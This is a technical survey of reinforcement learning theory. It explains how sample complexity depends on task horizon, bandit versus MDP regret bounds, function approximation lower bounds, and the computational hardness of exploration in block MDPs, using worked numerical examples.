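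The exponential factor depends on the size of the rewards as well as the number of steps. The exponent is half of the largest total reward that a segment can reach, so if the total for a whole episode never exceeds 1, the factor for a single verdict is about 1.6. The agent needs many more episodes when the judge sees long episodes that are almost all good or almost all bad, because nearly identical verdicts give it very little to learn from.

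## Whether longer tasks need more data

An agent that receives only yes-or-no feedback can need exponentially more episodes as a task gets longer. An agent that sees every state and reward avoids this exponential growth, but a longer task still gives it more decisions to get right. Until 2020, nobody knew whether having more decisions was enough to make longer tasks need more data.

If the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, the best achievable regret in a contextual bandit with S states, A actions and K episodes is about √(SAK). Finding a policy within ε of the best takes about SA/ε² episodes, or 2,000 with ten states, two actions and ε = 0.1. In the worst case an MDP needs at least as many, because a contextual bandit is an MDP with a horizon of 1. The open question was how many more episodes a longer horizon H requires.

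Jiang and Agarwal (2018), in *Open Problem*, noted that the best guarantees of the time barely depended on the horizon H. They suspected that common technical assumptions, such as capping every reward at 1/H, hid the difficulty of longer tasks. Without such assumptions, they conjectured, the number of episodes needed must grow with some power of H.

### Why length seemed to matter

The intuition behind the conjecture is that small errors add up. If an agent's estimate of where its actions lead is off by 0.001 at each step, its estimate of a policy's value after 100 steps can be off by 0.1. To keep the total error over H steps below ε, each estimate must be accurate to about ε/H. Errors shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, so this takes about H²/ε² observations of each action in each state.

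For H = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is a million observations, compared with 100 for a single decision. A 100-step episode can supply up to 100 observations of the same state and action, but a million observations still take 10,000 episodes. By this reasoning, the 100-step task needs 100 times as many episodes as the single decision.

### Refuting the conjecture

In 2020, an algorithm whose data needs depend on H only through its logarithm refuted the conjecture. It combined two ideas.

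The first idea was to compare a limited set of N policies, which requires an amount of data that grows like log N. With ten states, two actions and a policy that may change at every step, N is 2^(10H), so log N grows in proportion to H. However, the agent only needs to consider policies that are optimal for some possible MDP, and it can treat nearly identical MDPs as one. If it rounds each transition probability by at most a fraction ε/H, the probability of any trajectory changes by a factor of at most about 1 + ε, because H small factors multiply. The best policy for the rounded MDP then has a value within about 2ε of the best possible in the real one. The agent can ignore transitions so rare that they would almost never happen during an episode.

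Ten states and two actions give 200 transition probabilities. Keeping one policy for each rounded MDP gives a set known as a policy net, whose size is roughly as follows for ε = 0.1:

| Steps per episode | All policies | Policies in the net |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10^3,010 | about 10^1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^3,010,300 | about 10^1,650 |

If the episode is a thousand times longer, the logarithm of the number of policies is also a thousand times larger, but the logarithm of the net's size is only about 65% larger.

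The second idea was to reuse the same observations to test every policy in the net. The agent does this by simulating episodes:

1. For each state and action, it keeps a list of the next states it has observed, in order.
2. To test a policy, it starts in a starting state and looks up the action that the policy prescribes.
3. It takes the first unused entry on the list for that state and action as the next state, and does not use that entry again in the same simulation.
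4. It continues until the episode ends, then restores the lists and tests the next policy.
5. If a list runs out, it runs that policy in the real environment to collect more data.

Suppose the operator of the factory machine has run it four times when it was sound, and afterward it was sound, sound, worn and sound, in that order. The operator has also repaired it once when it was worn, which left it sound. With these observations, the operator can simulate the policy "repair it if it is worn" for five days: three days of running, one repair, and one more day of running, for a total of 2.0. Simulating the policy "never repair" uses the same first three observations, but then requires knowing what happens when a worn machine runs. The operator has not observed this, so has to run the real machine while it is worn to find out.

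A simulated episode is as good as a real one because the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on which policy chose the action or on which day. Simulating H steps may use up to H entries, but a real episode adds H new ones, so longer episodes supply the extra data that longer simulations need.

The algorithm settled the question of how much data a long task needs, but Zhang, Ji and Du (2022) note in *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* that it was computationally inefficient. No computer could check every policy in a net of 10^1,000, so nobody could use it.

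### An algorithm that runs

The same three researchers had already published a practical alternative, Monotonic Value Propagation (MVP), in 2021. Its regret is at most about √(SAK) + S²A, ignoring logarithmic factors, including one in H. The first term is the contextual bandit rate. The second is the extra regret from early learning, which grows with the number of episodes only through logarithmic factors.

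MVP plans by dynamic programming with an uncertainty bonus. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and taking the rewards as known, the score of an action at step h is

r(s, a) + (average estimated value of the next state) + √(Var/n) + 1/n,

with a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state, and Var is the variance of the next state's estimated value. The agent follows the actions with the highest scores.

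The bonus is small when the possible next states have similar values. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0.50 or one worth 0.52. Var is then 0.0001, and after 100 tries the bonus is 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011. A bonus that ignored the variance would be about 1/√100 = 0.1, and would make the agent try the action many more times even though the two states differ in value by only 0.02.

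A bonus of this kind can shrink when the estimated value of a poor next state rises, because that value moves closer to the others and the variance falls. An optimistic estimate at one step could then produce a score that is too low at the step before. MVP's constants prevent this by ensuring that raising the estimated value of any next state never lowers an action's score. This property, called "monotonic", ensures that optimism carries back from the last step to the first.

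### Why variance does not pile up

Because the scores are optimistic, the agent's loss in an episode is at most roughly the sum of the bonuses along its path. That sum has H terms, but it doesn't grow with H because the variances of the steps add up to a fixed total.

In a game between two equal players, where a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the value is 0.5 at the start and either 0 or 1 at the end, so the variance of the result is 0.25. Each move changes the value by an unpredictable amount, and these changes add up to the difference between the start and the end. Since no change can be predicted from the earlier ones, their variances add up to 0.25, however long the game is. The average variance per move is therefore 0.025 in a game of ten moves and 0.00025 in a game of 1,000.

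The sum of all the terms √(Var/n) over K episodes is at most

√(sum of all variances) × √(sum of all 1/n),

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The variances add up to at most about K/4. For a single state and action, 1/n takes the values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to roughly the logarithm of the number of visits. There are SA such combinations, each with at most KH visits, so the second sum is at most about SA · log(KH). Multiplying gives about √(SAK · log(KH)).

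The horizon now appears only inside a logarithm. With 10,000 episodes, increasing the episode length from 100 steps to a million raises this term by about 29%. If the agent had used the simpler bonus 1/√n, the sum would have been about √(HSAK). This corresponds to the factor of H in the number of episodes, as expected from the argument about accumulating errors.

### Removing the horizon entirely

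A logarithm of H is harmless unless episodes are enormously long. Zhang, Ji and Du give the extreme case of H = 2ᴷ, where log H is proportional to K and the guarantee becomes useless. A 2021 result showed that even this dependence was unnecessary, but the number of episodes it required grew exponentially with the number of states. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* brought the regret down to about √(S⁹A³K). *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reached √(SAK) + S⁸A³, the first bound without H whose main term matches the contextual bandit rate.

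One source of log H is the sum of 1/n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited a combination so far. If the agent visits a combination a million times in each of 1,000 episodes, the sum over all billion visits is about 21. But if the sum starts after the first million visits, it is only about log(1,000), or 7, which depends on the number of episodes and not on their length. The 2022 algorithm therefore collects early samples deliberately, using one policy to reach a chosen state and another to gather as many samples there as possible.

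The other source is that the agent uses one estimate of the transition probabilities at every step, while the value function changes from step to step. Ensuring that the estimate is accurate for H different value functions at once adds a factor of log H. Zhou and colleagues use the fact that rewards are never negative, so a state cannot become more valuable as time runs out. If the agent rounds values down to multiples of 0.01, each of the ten states can drop at most 100 times, so there are at most 1,001 different rounded value functions, even in an episode with a million steps. Rounding can add variance, so they round only the values far from the average value of the possible next states.

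They also made exploration more efficient. Earlier horizon-free algorithms explored without regard to reward. The new one follows its optimistic plan and explores only when it reaches a combination it has not tried enough. To leave time for exploring, it plans for a slightly shorter episode and reserves the remaining steps. Zhou and colleagues proved that planning for the shorter episode loses little reward. With ten states, for example, the last step of a 1,010-step episode adds at most 1% to the best achievable reward.

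### What the start-up terms mean

The bounds look very different with numbers plugged in. The table evaluates them for ten states and two actions, ignoring logarithms. The last column gives the number of episodes after which the start-up term is no larger than the bandit term.

| Bound | Regret | Dependence on H | Start-up period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MVP, 2021 | √(SAK) + S²A | Logarithmic | 2,000 episodes |
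| Horizon-free, 2022 | √(S⁹A³K) | None | Never reaches the bandit rate |
| Zhou and colleagues | √(SAK) + S⁸A³ | None | about 3 × 10¹⁶ episodes |
| Lower bound | √(SAK) | None | None |

The 2022 bound is 20,000 times the bandit rate no matter how much data the agent has. The 2026 bound eventually matches the bandit rate, but its start-up term is 800 million. Since an agent can lose at most 1 per episode, the 2026 bound gives no useful guarantee for the first 800 million episodes.

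The older MVP bound is therefore better for any realistic task. Even with a million steps per episode, where counting log H makes MVP's main term 3.7 times larger, the 2026 bound would become smaller than MVP's only after about 4 × 10¹⁵ episodes. These are upper bounds, and the newer algorithm may perform much better than its guarantee, but a designer has no reason to prefer it based on the proof.

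The remaining theoretical question is whether an MDP agent must sometimes do worse than a bandit agent when data is limited. A contextual bandit guarantee starts to be informative after about SA episodes, and MVP's after about S²A. With 1,000 states and two actions, those are 2,000 and two million episodes, and nobody knows the answer for the range in between. Zhou and colleagues suggest trying either to eliminate the start-up term or to prove that it must grow faster than SA. A proof of the latter would show that planning requires extra data, though the disadvantage is temporary.

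### Where the familiar H³ comes from

Textbooks and papers often state that learning an MDP takes about SAH³/ε² episodes. This rate is compatible with the results above, despite the apparent conflict, because they describe different problems. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the rate is achievable for any amount of data, and it matches a known lower bound.

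Two of the three factors of H come from the scale of the rewards. The H³ formula applies when each reward can be as large as 1, and dividing all rewards by H turns SAH³/ε² into SAH/ε².

The last factor comes from transitions that may differ at every step. If the factory machine wears out at one rate on Monday and another on Tuesday, the agent learns nothing about Tuesday from Monday's data. It has to learn about SAH combinations of state, action and step, instead of SA combinations of state and action. When the transitions are the same at every step, the agent can pool its data across steps, and this factor disappears as well.

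The table shows the size of each effect for ten states, two actions and 100 steps:

| Problem | Formula | Episodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards up to 1 per step, total within 0.1 of the best | SAH³/ε² | 2 billion |
| Total within 10% of the maximum | SAH/ε² | 200,000 |
| The same, with identical transitions at every step | SA/ε² | 2,000 |

MVP's start-up term adds about S²A/ε, or another 2,000 episodes, to the last row.

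A designer who knows that the environment works the same way at every step should therefore use an algorithm that relies on this. Treating each step separately is safer, but in this example the agent then needs up to 100 times as much data.

The problem with step-dependent transitions is harder, but theorists understand it better, because there the start-up period is gone. Earlier algorithms had the best possible rate only for very large K. Zhang and colleagues list how many episodes each needed first, and their formulas give these numbers for the same example:

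| Algorithm | Start-up period | Episodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UCBVI (2017) | S³AH³ | 2 billion |
| UCB-Adv (2020) | S⁶A⁴H²⁷ | about 10⁶¹ |
| Q-Earlysettled-Adv (2021) | SAH⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| MVP (2021) | S³AH | 200,000 |
| Modified MVP (2023) | None | From the first episode |

UCB-Adv and Q-Earlysettled-Adv are both model-free. Chen and colleagues write that standard Q-learning is also suboptimal in some regimes, and that it is still unknown whether any model-free method can match the model-based ones at every amount of data while using less memory.

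### Tasks that never restart

An episode limits the damage from a mistake because the agent starts afresh when the episode ends. In a process without episodes, the agent has to find its way back from a bad state, and the time this takes plays the role of the horizon. The usual measure is the diameter D, the average number of steps needed to get from one state to another by the fastest route, for the pair of states where this number is largest.

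*Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) proves that some start-up regret is unavoidable here. For any algorithm, even one given the problem's scale in advance, there is an MDP in which the regret after T steps is at least T/4 throughout the first DSA/32 steps. With ten states, two actions and D = 1,000, the agent loses on average at least a quarter of the available reward per step during the first 625 steps. The best known upper bound on the start-up regret is S times the lower bound, and closing that gap may be very difficult.

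After the start-up period, the regret in such a process grows like √(D′SAT), where D′ is the gap in long-run value between the best and worst states. When some states are much better than others, mistakes lose more reward and learning takes longer. The same is true of episodic tasks when rewards are scaled so that each can reach 1. The regret of √(SAK) then becomes H√(SAK), which equals √(HSAT), where T = HK is the number of decisions.

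### When the problem turns out to be a bandit

Comparing one MDP episode with one bandit round is useful in theory, but a designer often has a stream of decisions and has to choose how to model it. Suppose an app sends 100 messages to each user. If the messages don't affect later contexts, a bandit algorithm can treat them as 100 separate rounds, and its regret over T messages is about √(SAT). In the worst MDP with the same S, A and T, and with H = 100, the regret is at least about √(HSAT), which is ten times larger. An algorithm designed for that worst case could need 100 times as much data to reach the same average loss, even though the app doesn't need to plan ahead.

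This penalty is avoidable. Zanette and Brunskill (2018), in *Problem Dependent Reinforcement Learning Bounds Which Can Identify Bandit Structure in MDPs*, analysed the MDP algorithm UBEV-S. When the problem is a contextual bandit, the main term of its regret is √(SAT), the same as for a bandit algorithm. The agent doesn't need to be told which kind of problem it is in. It also doesn't run a separate test, unlike the Bayesian method that switches between a bandit algorithm and a planning one.

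The agent is uncertain about both the reward and the next state. Uncertainty about rewards adds about √(SAT) to the regret in any problem. Uncertainty about the next state adds more when the possible next states differ greatly in value. An earlier version of the algorithm used the worst case, giving each action a bonus proportional to the number of steps left. UBEV-S instead bases the bonus on the gap between the highest and lowest estimated values of the next states, plus a correction for errors in those estimates.

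In a contextual bandit, that gap is at most 1 whatever the horizon, because any two contexts lead to the same future on average and differ only in the reward available now. With 99 steps left and 100 tries of an action, the old bonus for the next state is about 99 × 0.1 = 9.9, leaving out logarithms. The new bonus is about 0.1 once the estimates are accurate.

Early on, the estimates are inaccurate and the estimated gap is large. But in a bandit the contexts arrive regardless of what the agent does, so it soon has data on all of them, and the estimated gap shrinks fast enough that the extra regret does not grow like √T. This would not work in every MDP, since the agent may rarely visit some states.

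The extra regret is still large. If μ is the probability of the rarest context, it is about

S²AH^2.5/√μ + SAH²/μ.

With ten equally likely contexts, two actions and 100 steps, this comes to about 65 million. An agent can lose at most 1 per step, so for the first 650,000 episodes the guarantee is no better than assuming the maximum loss. The start-up term in the algorithm's ordinary MDP guarantee is about as large in this example, so adapting to the bandit does not weaken the guarantee. Adapting weakens it more as contexts become rarer.

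A year later, Zanette and Brunskill (2019), in *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge*, introduced EULER, an algorithm with tighter guarantees in several kinds of easier MDP, again without being told which kind it faces. The paper also gave the first partial answer to Jiang and Agarwal's question. With total reward scaled to 1, EULER's regret depends only logarithmically on the horizon, but this holds only after a start-up period that grows with the horizon.

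### Problems easier than the worst case

The claim that long tasks need no more data than short ones applies to the hardest problem with a given number of states and actions. Particular problems can still differ greatly. For example, when the best action in each state beats the others by a clear margin, regret can grow much more slowly than √K. Zhang, Ji and Du note that theorists have proved a gap between MDPs and contextual bandits for regret bounds that depend on these margins, so an MDP with clear margins can be harder than a bandit with the same margins.

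Some MDPs are much easier than the worst case. Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed that their modified MVP has regret of about √(SAH²Kv), where v is the expected total reward of the best policy and each reward is at most 1. If even the best policy earns only 1 point out of a possible 100, this bound is a tenth of the general one, and the agent needs a hundredth of the episodes to reach the same average loss. In an environment with almost no randomness, the regret soon stops growing, apart from logarithmic terms, because a single try of an action shows where it leads. The combination lock is such an environment, which is why seeing the states helped so much there.

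The agent does not need to know any of this in advance, but it cannot use structure that it cannot detect. MVP, for example, would have to try each of a shop's stock levels separately, even though orders do not affect demand.

### When longer tasks have more states

All the bounds keep S fixed while H grows. That is reasonable for the factory machine, which is either sound or worn however long the task lasts. But many longer tasks also have more states. If a user's reaction to a message depends on which of the last ten days included one, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. If it depends on the last 20 days, there are about a million, and an agent that treats each of them separately gets no useful guarantee until it has seen about two million users. If the state has to include the whole history, the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the task.

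A contextual bandit with a million contexts has the same problem, so planning itself is not the cause. But the problem arises more often in MDPs, because a state has to include everything about the past that affects the future, while a context only has to include what helps to predict the immediate reward. Agents in tasks with so many states have to generalise from the states they have visited to similar ones. The horizon can then matter again, because in some problems the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with it.

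## Whether good prediction is enough when states are too many to visit

To generalise from the states it has visited to similar ones, an agent needs a model, such as a linear formula or a neural network, that estimates rewards or values.

Theorists usually start by assuming realizability, which means that the class of functions the agent searches contains the true one. In a contextual bandit, the true function is the average reward r(x, a), and in an MDP it is usually the optimal value function Q⋆. Then a bandit agent that predicts well can also act well, but an MDP agent with an equally good class of functions may still need exponentially many episodes to act well.

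### Turning predictions into actions

LinUCB's uncertainty bonus comes from a formula for linear models. Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, introduced SquareCB, which works with any model that predicts rewards and needs no estimate of the model's uncertainty. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent observes the context and uses the model to predict the reward of each of the A actions.
2. It finds the action with the highest prediction. Every other action has a gap, which is the difference between the highest prediction and its own.
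3. It gives each of those other actions a probability of 1/(A + γ·gap), and gives the rest of the probability to the action with the highest prediction.
4. It draws an action, observes the reward, and updates the model with this new example.

The number γ sets how strongly the agent favours high predictions. Let E be a limit on the model's total squared prediction error over T rounds. Leaving out a small correction, Foster and Rakhlin set γ to √(AT/E), so an agent with a more accurate model explores less. If the agent knows that one of about 3,000 candidate functions is correct, a standard forecasting method keeps E at about 16 however long it runs. With four articles and 10,000 rounds, γ is then √(40,000/16) = 50. One round might look like this:

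| Article | Predicted click rate | Gap | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | none | 0.647 (the rest) |
| B | 0.48 | 0.02 | 1/(4 + 1) = 0.200 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1/(4 + 5) = 0.111 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1/(4 + 20) = 0.042 |

An ε-greedy agent would try B and D equally often, although D is almost certainly worse.

### From prediction error to regret

Foster and Rakhlin proved that the expected regret of each round is at most

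2A/γ + (γ/4) · (expected squared prediction error for the action the agent takes).

In the example, this is 0.16 plus 12.5 times the squared error. Over 10,000 rounds, the total is at most 1,600 + 12.5 × 16 = 1,800, or 0.18 per round. With a million rounds, γ rises to 500 and the limit falls to 0.018 per round. In general, regret grows like √(AT·E), compared with √(SAT) in the tabular case, so the model's total squared prediction error E replaces the number of contexts S.

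To see why the method works, suppose that article C's true click rate is 0.70 but the model predicts 0.40. The agent shows C in one round out of nine, and the prediction is then off by 0.30, so C adds 0.09/9 = 0.01 to the expected squared error of each round. The total expected squared error cannot exceed about 16, so the model can make this mistake for only about 1,600 rounds. The agent shows an article with a larger gap less often, so a mistake about it takes longer to correct. But the model would have to be wrong by more than the gap for that article to be the best, and larger errors reach the limit faster. The formula for the probabilities balances these two effects.

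The guarantee weakens gradually when realizability fails. If there are four actions and the best function in the class is off by up to 0.01, the extra loss is at most about 0.1 per round.

SquareCB's regret grows with the square root of the number of actions, whereas the best methods for linear models have regret that grows only logarithmically with that number. Learning is also slower with richer models. For neural networks with a limit on the size of their weights, the best possible regret grows like T^(3/4), so halving the average regret takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times when regret grows like √T. Regret can still grow like √T even when the best action leads by 1/4 in every context, as Foster and Rakhlin showed with a class of about √(2T) functions.

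### Why the argument fails when decisions follow one another

SquareCB relies on each trial giving a label whose average is the value being predicted. In a bandit, that label is the reward, which averages r(x, a) whatever the agent does next. In an MDP, the agent needs to predict Q⋆, which includes later rewards under the best later choices, but it only observes later rewards under its own choices. If an agent presses the correct first button of a 20-press combination lock and then makes a mistake, it earns 0, the same as if the first button had been wrong.

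Q-learning avoids this by using the model's own estimate of the next state's value as part of the label. Any error in that estimate becomes an error in the label. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, names exploration and this error amplification as the two difficulties that set reinforcement learning apart from supervised learning.

Suppose a process has two states, both of which lead to the second, and no rewards. A model with a single weight w predicts a value of w for the first state and 2w for the second. All true values are 0, so w = 0 is exactly right and realizability holds. The agent works backward from the last step, using a log that contains only moves out of the first state. If its weight for the last step is 0.001 instead of 0, it values the second state at 0.002. That value becomes the label for the first state one step earlier, so the new weight is 0.002. The error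 doubles with each step and reaches about 1 after ten steps.

More varied data would not fix this. With equal numbers of records from both states, least squares would still multiply the error by 1.2 at every step. A bandit agent could not make this mistake, because its labels are real rewards, which here are always 0.

### Exactly linear values can still take exponential data

The regret of a linear bandit can depend on the number of features d instead of the number of contexts. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that MDPs have no similar guarantee even when Q⋆ is exactly linear, meaning that the optimal value of each action is a weighted sum of d known features. In the worst case, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with d or with the horizon H, whichever gives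 the smaller number, even if the agent has a simulator that lets it try any action in any state.

The construction uses the fact that a space with many dimensions has room for exponentially many directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. Each action corresponds to one such direction. The unknown weights point along the direction of one action, which is the best action wherever the outcome is still open. The agent learns almost nothing about the weights from trying any other action, because that action's direction is nearly at right angles to theirs.

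The special action gives its full reward immediately and effectively ends the episode. The other actions lead deeper into a tree of states and can give a reward only at the last step. At the first step, the special action is better than the others by at least 1/4, but this lead shrinks by a constant factor at each step. If the factor is 2, the lead is about one two-millionth by step 20, and the randomness in the rewards hides it. The agent must either find the special action by luck among exponentially many or measure an exponentially small difference.

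Only the last rewards in this construction are random. Weisz and colleagues point out that in an MDP with no randomness, an earlier algorithm makes at most d bad choices, however many episodes it runs.

### A clear margin does not help without a simulator

That proof depends on tiny differences in value, so it doesn't apply when the best action always leads by a clear margin. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) showed that with such a margin, learning is easy for an agent with a simulator but can still be hard for one without.

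In their construction, the best action leads by at least 1/24 in every state. With 4,000 features and 20 steps, it works as follows:

- There are about a million ordinary states and as many actions. One action, a⋆, is best in all of these states.
- After any other action, the episode continues with a probability of at most 1/2. Otherwise the agent moves to a final state where it can learn nothing more.
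- Before the last step, the rewards and transitions of the other actions are the same whichever action is a⋆.
- At the last step, rewards are exactly linear in the features, so they reveal the weights.

The agent can therefore learn something only by choosing a⋆ or surviving to the last step. It survives less than once in 500,000 episodes. It tries fewer than two actions per episode on average, so finding a⋆ by luck takes hundreds of thousands of episodes. Adding one step and 200 features roughly doubles the number of episodes needed for either.

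If a simulator could place the agent directly at the last step, the agent could solve the problem with about 4,001 well-chosen queries, one for each unknown weight. Wang and colleagues note that in tabular problems, by contrast, the known data requirements are nearly the same with and without a simulator.

Both constructions are worst cases that use exponentially many actions. They rule out a guarantee that covers every MDP with a linear Q⋆, but a particular task with linear values may still be easy.

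### Conditions that restore learning

Theorists have proved that learning takes a reasonable amount of data under several stronger conditions, most of which restrict the environment as well as the agent's model.

| Condition | What it demands | Learnable with polynomially many samples? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear Q⋆ | The best policy's values are weighted sums of the features | Not in general |
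| Linear values for all policies | Every policy's values are weighted sums of the features | Yes, with a simulator |
| Bellman completeness | Putting any function in the class through the Bellman equation gives another function in the class | Yes |
| Linear MDP | Rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in the features | Yes |
| Low Bellman rank | Q⋆ is in the class, and a few numbers determine a candidate's average errors under every policy | Yes |

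**Bellman completeness** requires that applying the Bellman update to any value function the model can represent gives another function it can represent. This rules out the doubling error in the two-state example, where the model can represent only value pairs of the form (w, 2w). Both states lead to the second one, so the update turns this pair into (2w, 2w), which the model cannot represent unless w is 0. With completeness, the model can represent the correct answer to each regression, as it can in a bandit. Given varied enough data, errors then add up from step to step instead of multiplying.

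A designer can make realizability more likely by using a larger model, because adding functions to a class never removes the true one. Completeness is harder to ensure because adding a function can break it. The class must then also contain the Bellman update of that function.

A linear MDP satisfies completeness for linear functions. Because its transition probabilities are linear in the features, the average value of the next state is too, whatever values the agent assigns to the states. Assuming linear transitions is strong because it restricts how the environment moves between all its states, not only how good those states are.

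Assuming that every policy's values are linear in the features is weaker than assuming a linear MDP, but small violations of it matter. Suppose d features can represent every policy's values only to within ε. Weisz and colleagues report that a planner with a simulator can efficiently get within about √d·ε of the best policy, but that getting within about ε takes exponentially many queries. With 100 features and ε = 0.01, the efficient planner is guaranteed to get within only about 0.1 of the best policy.

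*Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2016) introduced Bellman rank and an algorithm for problems where it is low. The amount of data the algorithm needs does not depend on how many different observations exist. The Bellman rank is the rank of a table with a row for each policy that could bring the agent to a given step and a column for each candidate value function. Each entry is the candidate's average Bellman error, which is the value it predicts minus the sum of the reward and the value it predicts for the next state.

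Suppose a robot's camera can produce billions of images, but only ten underlying situations determine what happens next and what the value functions predict. A candidate's average error under a policy then depends only on the policy's ten probabilities of reaching those situations and the candidate's ten average errors in them, so the rank is at most ten. The agent can repeatedly follow the candidate that predicts the most reward. If the reward falls short, the new data rule out that candidate and many others. When the rank is low, this can happen only a limited number of times before a candidate earns the reward it predicts.

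Wang and colleagues also found conditions under which a clear margin is enough without a simulator. One is that a policy's losses do not come mainly from a few rare states. In their hard example, some policies violate this condition by an exponentially large factor.

### Learning the best policy without a correct model

Realizability often fails in practice, so *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies a more modest goal. The agent has to come within ε of the best policy in a class that the designer supplies. This is called agnostic learning because it does not assume that any policy in the class is optimal or that any model is correct.

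In a bandit, the agent can score all the policies on one log of random actions, much as Microsoft's Decision Service does. With A actions, N policies and a tolerance of ε, this takes about A·log N/ε² rounds, or about 2,800 for two actions, a million policies and a tolerance of 0.1.

In an MDP, an episode is evidence about a policy's total reward only if every action matched the policy's choice. With A = 2 actions and H = 20 steps, random actions match a given policy about once in a million episodes. Evaluating N policies from random actions therefore takes about Aᴴ·log N/ε² episodes, or 1.4 billion, while testing each policy separately takes about N/ε², or 100 million. Jia and colleagues describe an earlier result that in the worst case, even with a simulator, any method needs at least about 1/ε² times the smallest of Aᴴ, N and SA samples, where S is the number of states.

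Many classes of policies are much easier than this, and Jia and colleagues introduced a measure called the spanning capacity to identify them. It is defined by a count:

1. Take any MDP without randomness, so that each policy follows a single fixed path.
2. At a given step, count the different pairs of state and action that at least one policy in the class reaches.
3. The spanning capacity is the largest such count over all steps and all MDPs of this kind.

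For a contextual bandit, the spanning capacity is at most A, because there is only one step and all paths start in the same state. For the class of all policies over a very large set of states, the spanning capacity is Aᴴ, because paths can branch at every step.

In a messaging app, each policy might always wait except in one state, where it sends a message. There is one such policy for each state, so the class may contain millions. But an app that always waits passes through only H states, and a policy can leave this path only at one of them. The spanning capacity is therefore H + 1. For 20 steps, that is 21 instead of about a million.

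With a simulator, the spanning capacity C determines how much data the agent needs. It needs at least about C/ε² samples, because the reward could be at any one of C state-action pairs and each path checks only one of them. About H·C·log N/ε² samples are enough, because the agent can simulate a tree containing every path the policies could take and use it to score every policy.

Without a simulator, a small spanning capacity does not guarantee that an agent can learn in a reasonable number of episodes. Jia and colleagues prove this with an environment that starts each episode at one of 2²ᴴ combination locks, chosen at random. For H = 20, that is about a trillion locks. An agent that leaves the right path will almost certainly never see that lock again, so it cannot try the other button. The states also have random labels, which hide whether the agent has left the path. For some classes, the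 number of episodes needed grows exponentially with H, although the spanning capacity grows much more slowly.

Jia and colleagues also showed that learning without a simulator is feasible when the spanning capacity is small and the policy class has an extra property, called the sunflower property. This property requires a small core set of policies such that every other policy in the class behaves like one of them except after passing through a few special states. The agent can then evaluate most of the class with data from the core policies and examine the special states separately. The class of apps that wait in all states but one has this property.

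Learning without value functions has another disadvantage. In some environments, all policies end up in roughly the same small set of situations, and agents with a realizable class of value functions can learn faster there. Li proved that agents with only a class of policies cannot always do so. In one such environment, they need exponentially many samples, even with a simulator.

### When prediction is easy to compute but exploration is not

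Even with enough data, an agent may need too much computing time to find a good policy. To study this, theorists often use the block MDP, in which a small number S of hidden states produce a huge number of possible observations. Each observation comes from only one hidden state. The agent knows a class Φ of possible decoders, which are functions from observations to hidden states, but not which decoder is correct.

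The amount of data needed for a block MDP depends on S, A, H and the logarithm of the number of decoders, but not on the number of observations. The obvious algorithms, however, check every decoder, which is infeasible for a class like neural networks. A more promising approach is to build on ordinary regression, which neural networks do well in practice. This works in a bandit, because acting well and regression are equally hard computationally. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, showed that it does not always work in an MDP.

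Their result relies on a problem called learning parities with noise, in which the task is to find a secret subset of n positions. Each example is a random string of n bits with an answer, which is 1 if the secret positions contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. If the secret positions are the first and third, for example, the string 1101 has one 1 there, so the answer is 1. The secret can be found quickly by solving a set of equations if every answer is correct, but the problem seems to become much harder when each answer flips with probability 1/2 − δ. Golowich and colleagues assume that, when this probability is very close to 1/2, the computing time grows faster than any fixed power of 1/δ. Nobody has proved this, but the fastest algorithms they cite are consistent with it.

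A simplified version of their MDP has two steps. The hidden state is a random bit b. The observation contains a noisy parity example, with its answer flipped if b is 1, and an encrypted copy of b, which ensures that a correct decoder exists. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and the next hidden state is 0 if the action equals b and 1 otherwise. To reach hidden state 0 reliably, the agent must learn to decode b from its observations.

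Suppose that the answers flip 49% of the time. The two learners then face different problems:

- **Prediction.** A regression learner gets labels that depend on b. If the labels are perfect, subtracting each label from the answer leaves an ordinary parity example that is wrong 49% of the time.
- **Exploration.** An exploring agent gets no labels. It can only compare the two observations of an episode, whose hidden states differ by the action it chose. Combining them cancels b, but it also combines the noise, and the result is wrong 49.98% of the time.

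Distinguishing a 49% error rate from random guessing takes about 10,000 examples, while distinguishing a 49.98% error rate from random guessing takes about 25 million. Under the assumption, computing time also grows steeply as the noise increases.

The full proof needs a longer MDP, because random actions explore a two-step one well. It also has to prevent a trick that works in a combination lock with camera images, where an agent can use its own first press as a label. The right and wrong buttons lead to different hidden states, so a model that learns to predict the press from the image that follows also learns to decode the image. In the full construction, the agent has to guess a new hidden bit at every step, and any fixed sequence of actions leads to the same distribution of hidden states, so the press carries no information about which state produced the image.

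Golowich and colleagues proved that for any constant C there is a family of block MDPs in which exploration takes at least (HAS·log|Φ|)^C times as long as regression, where |Φ| is the number of decoders. Under a different cryptographic assumption, they also proved that an agent with access to a regression solver whose running time is not counted still needs either exponential time or exponentially accurate answers from the solver.

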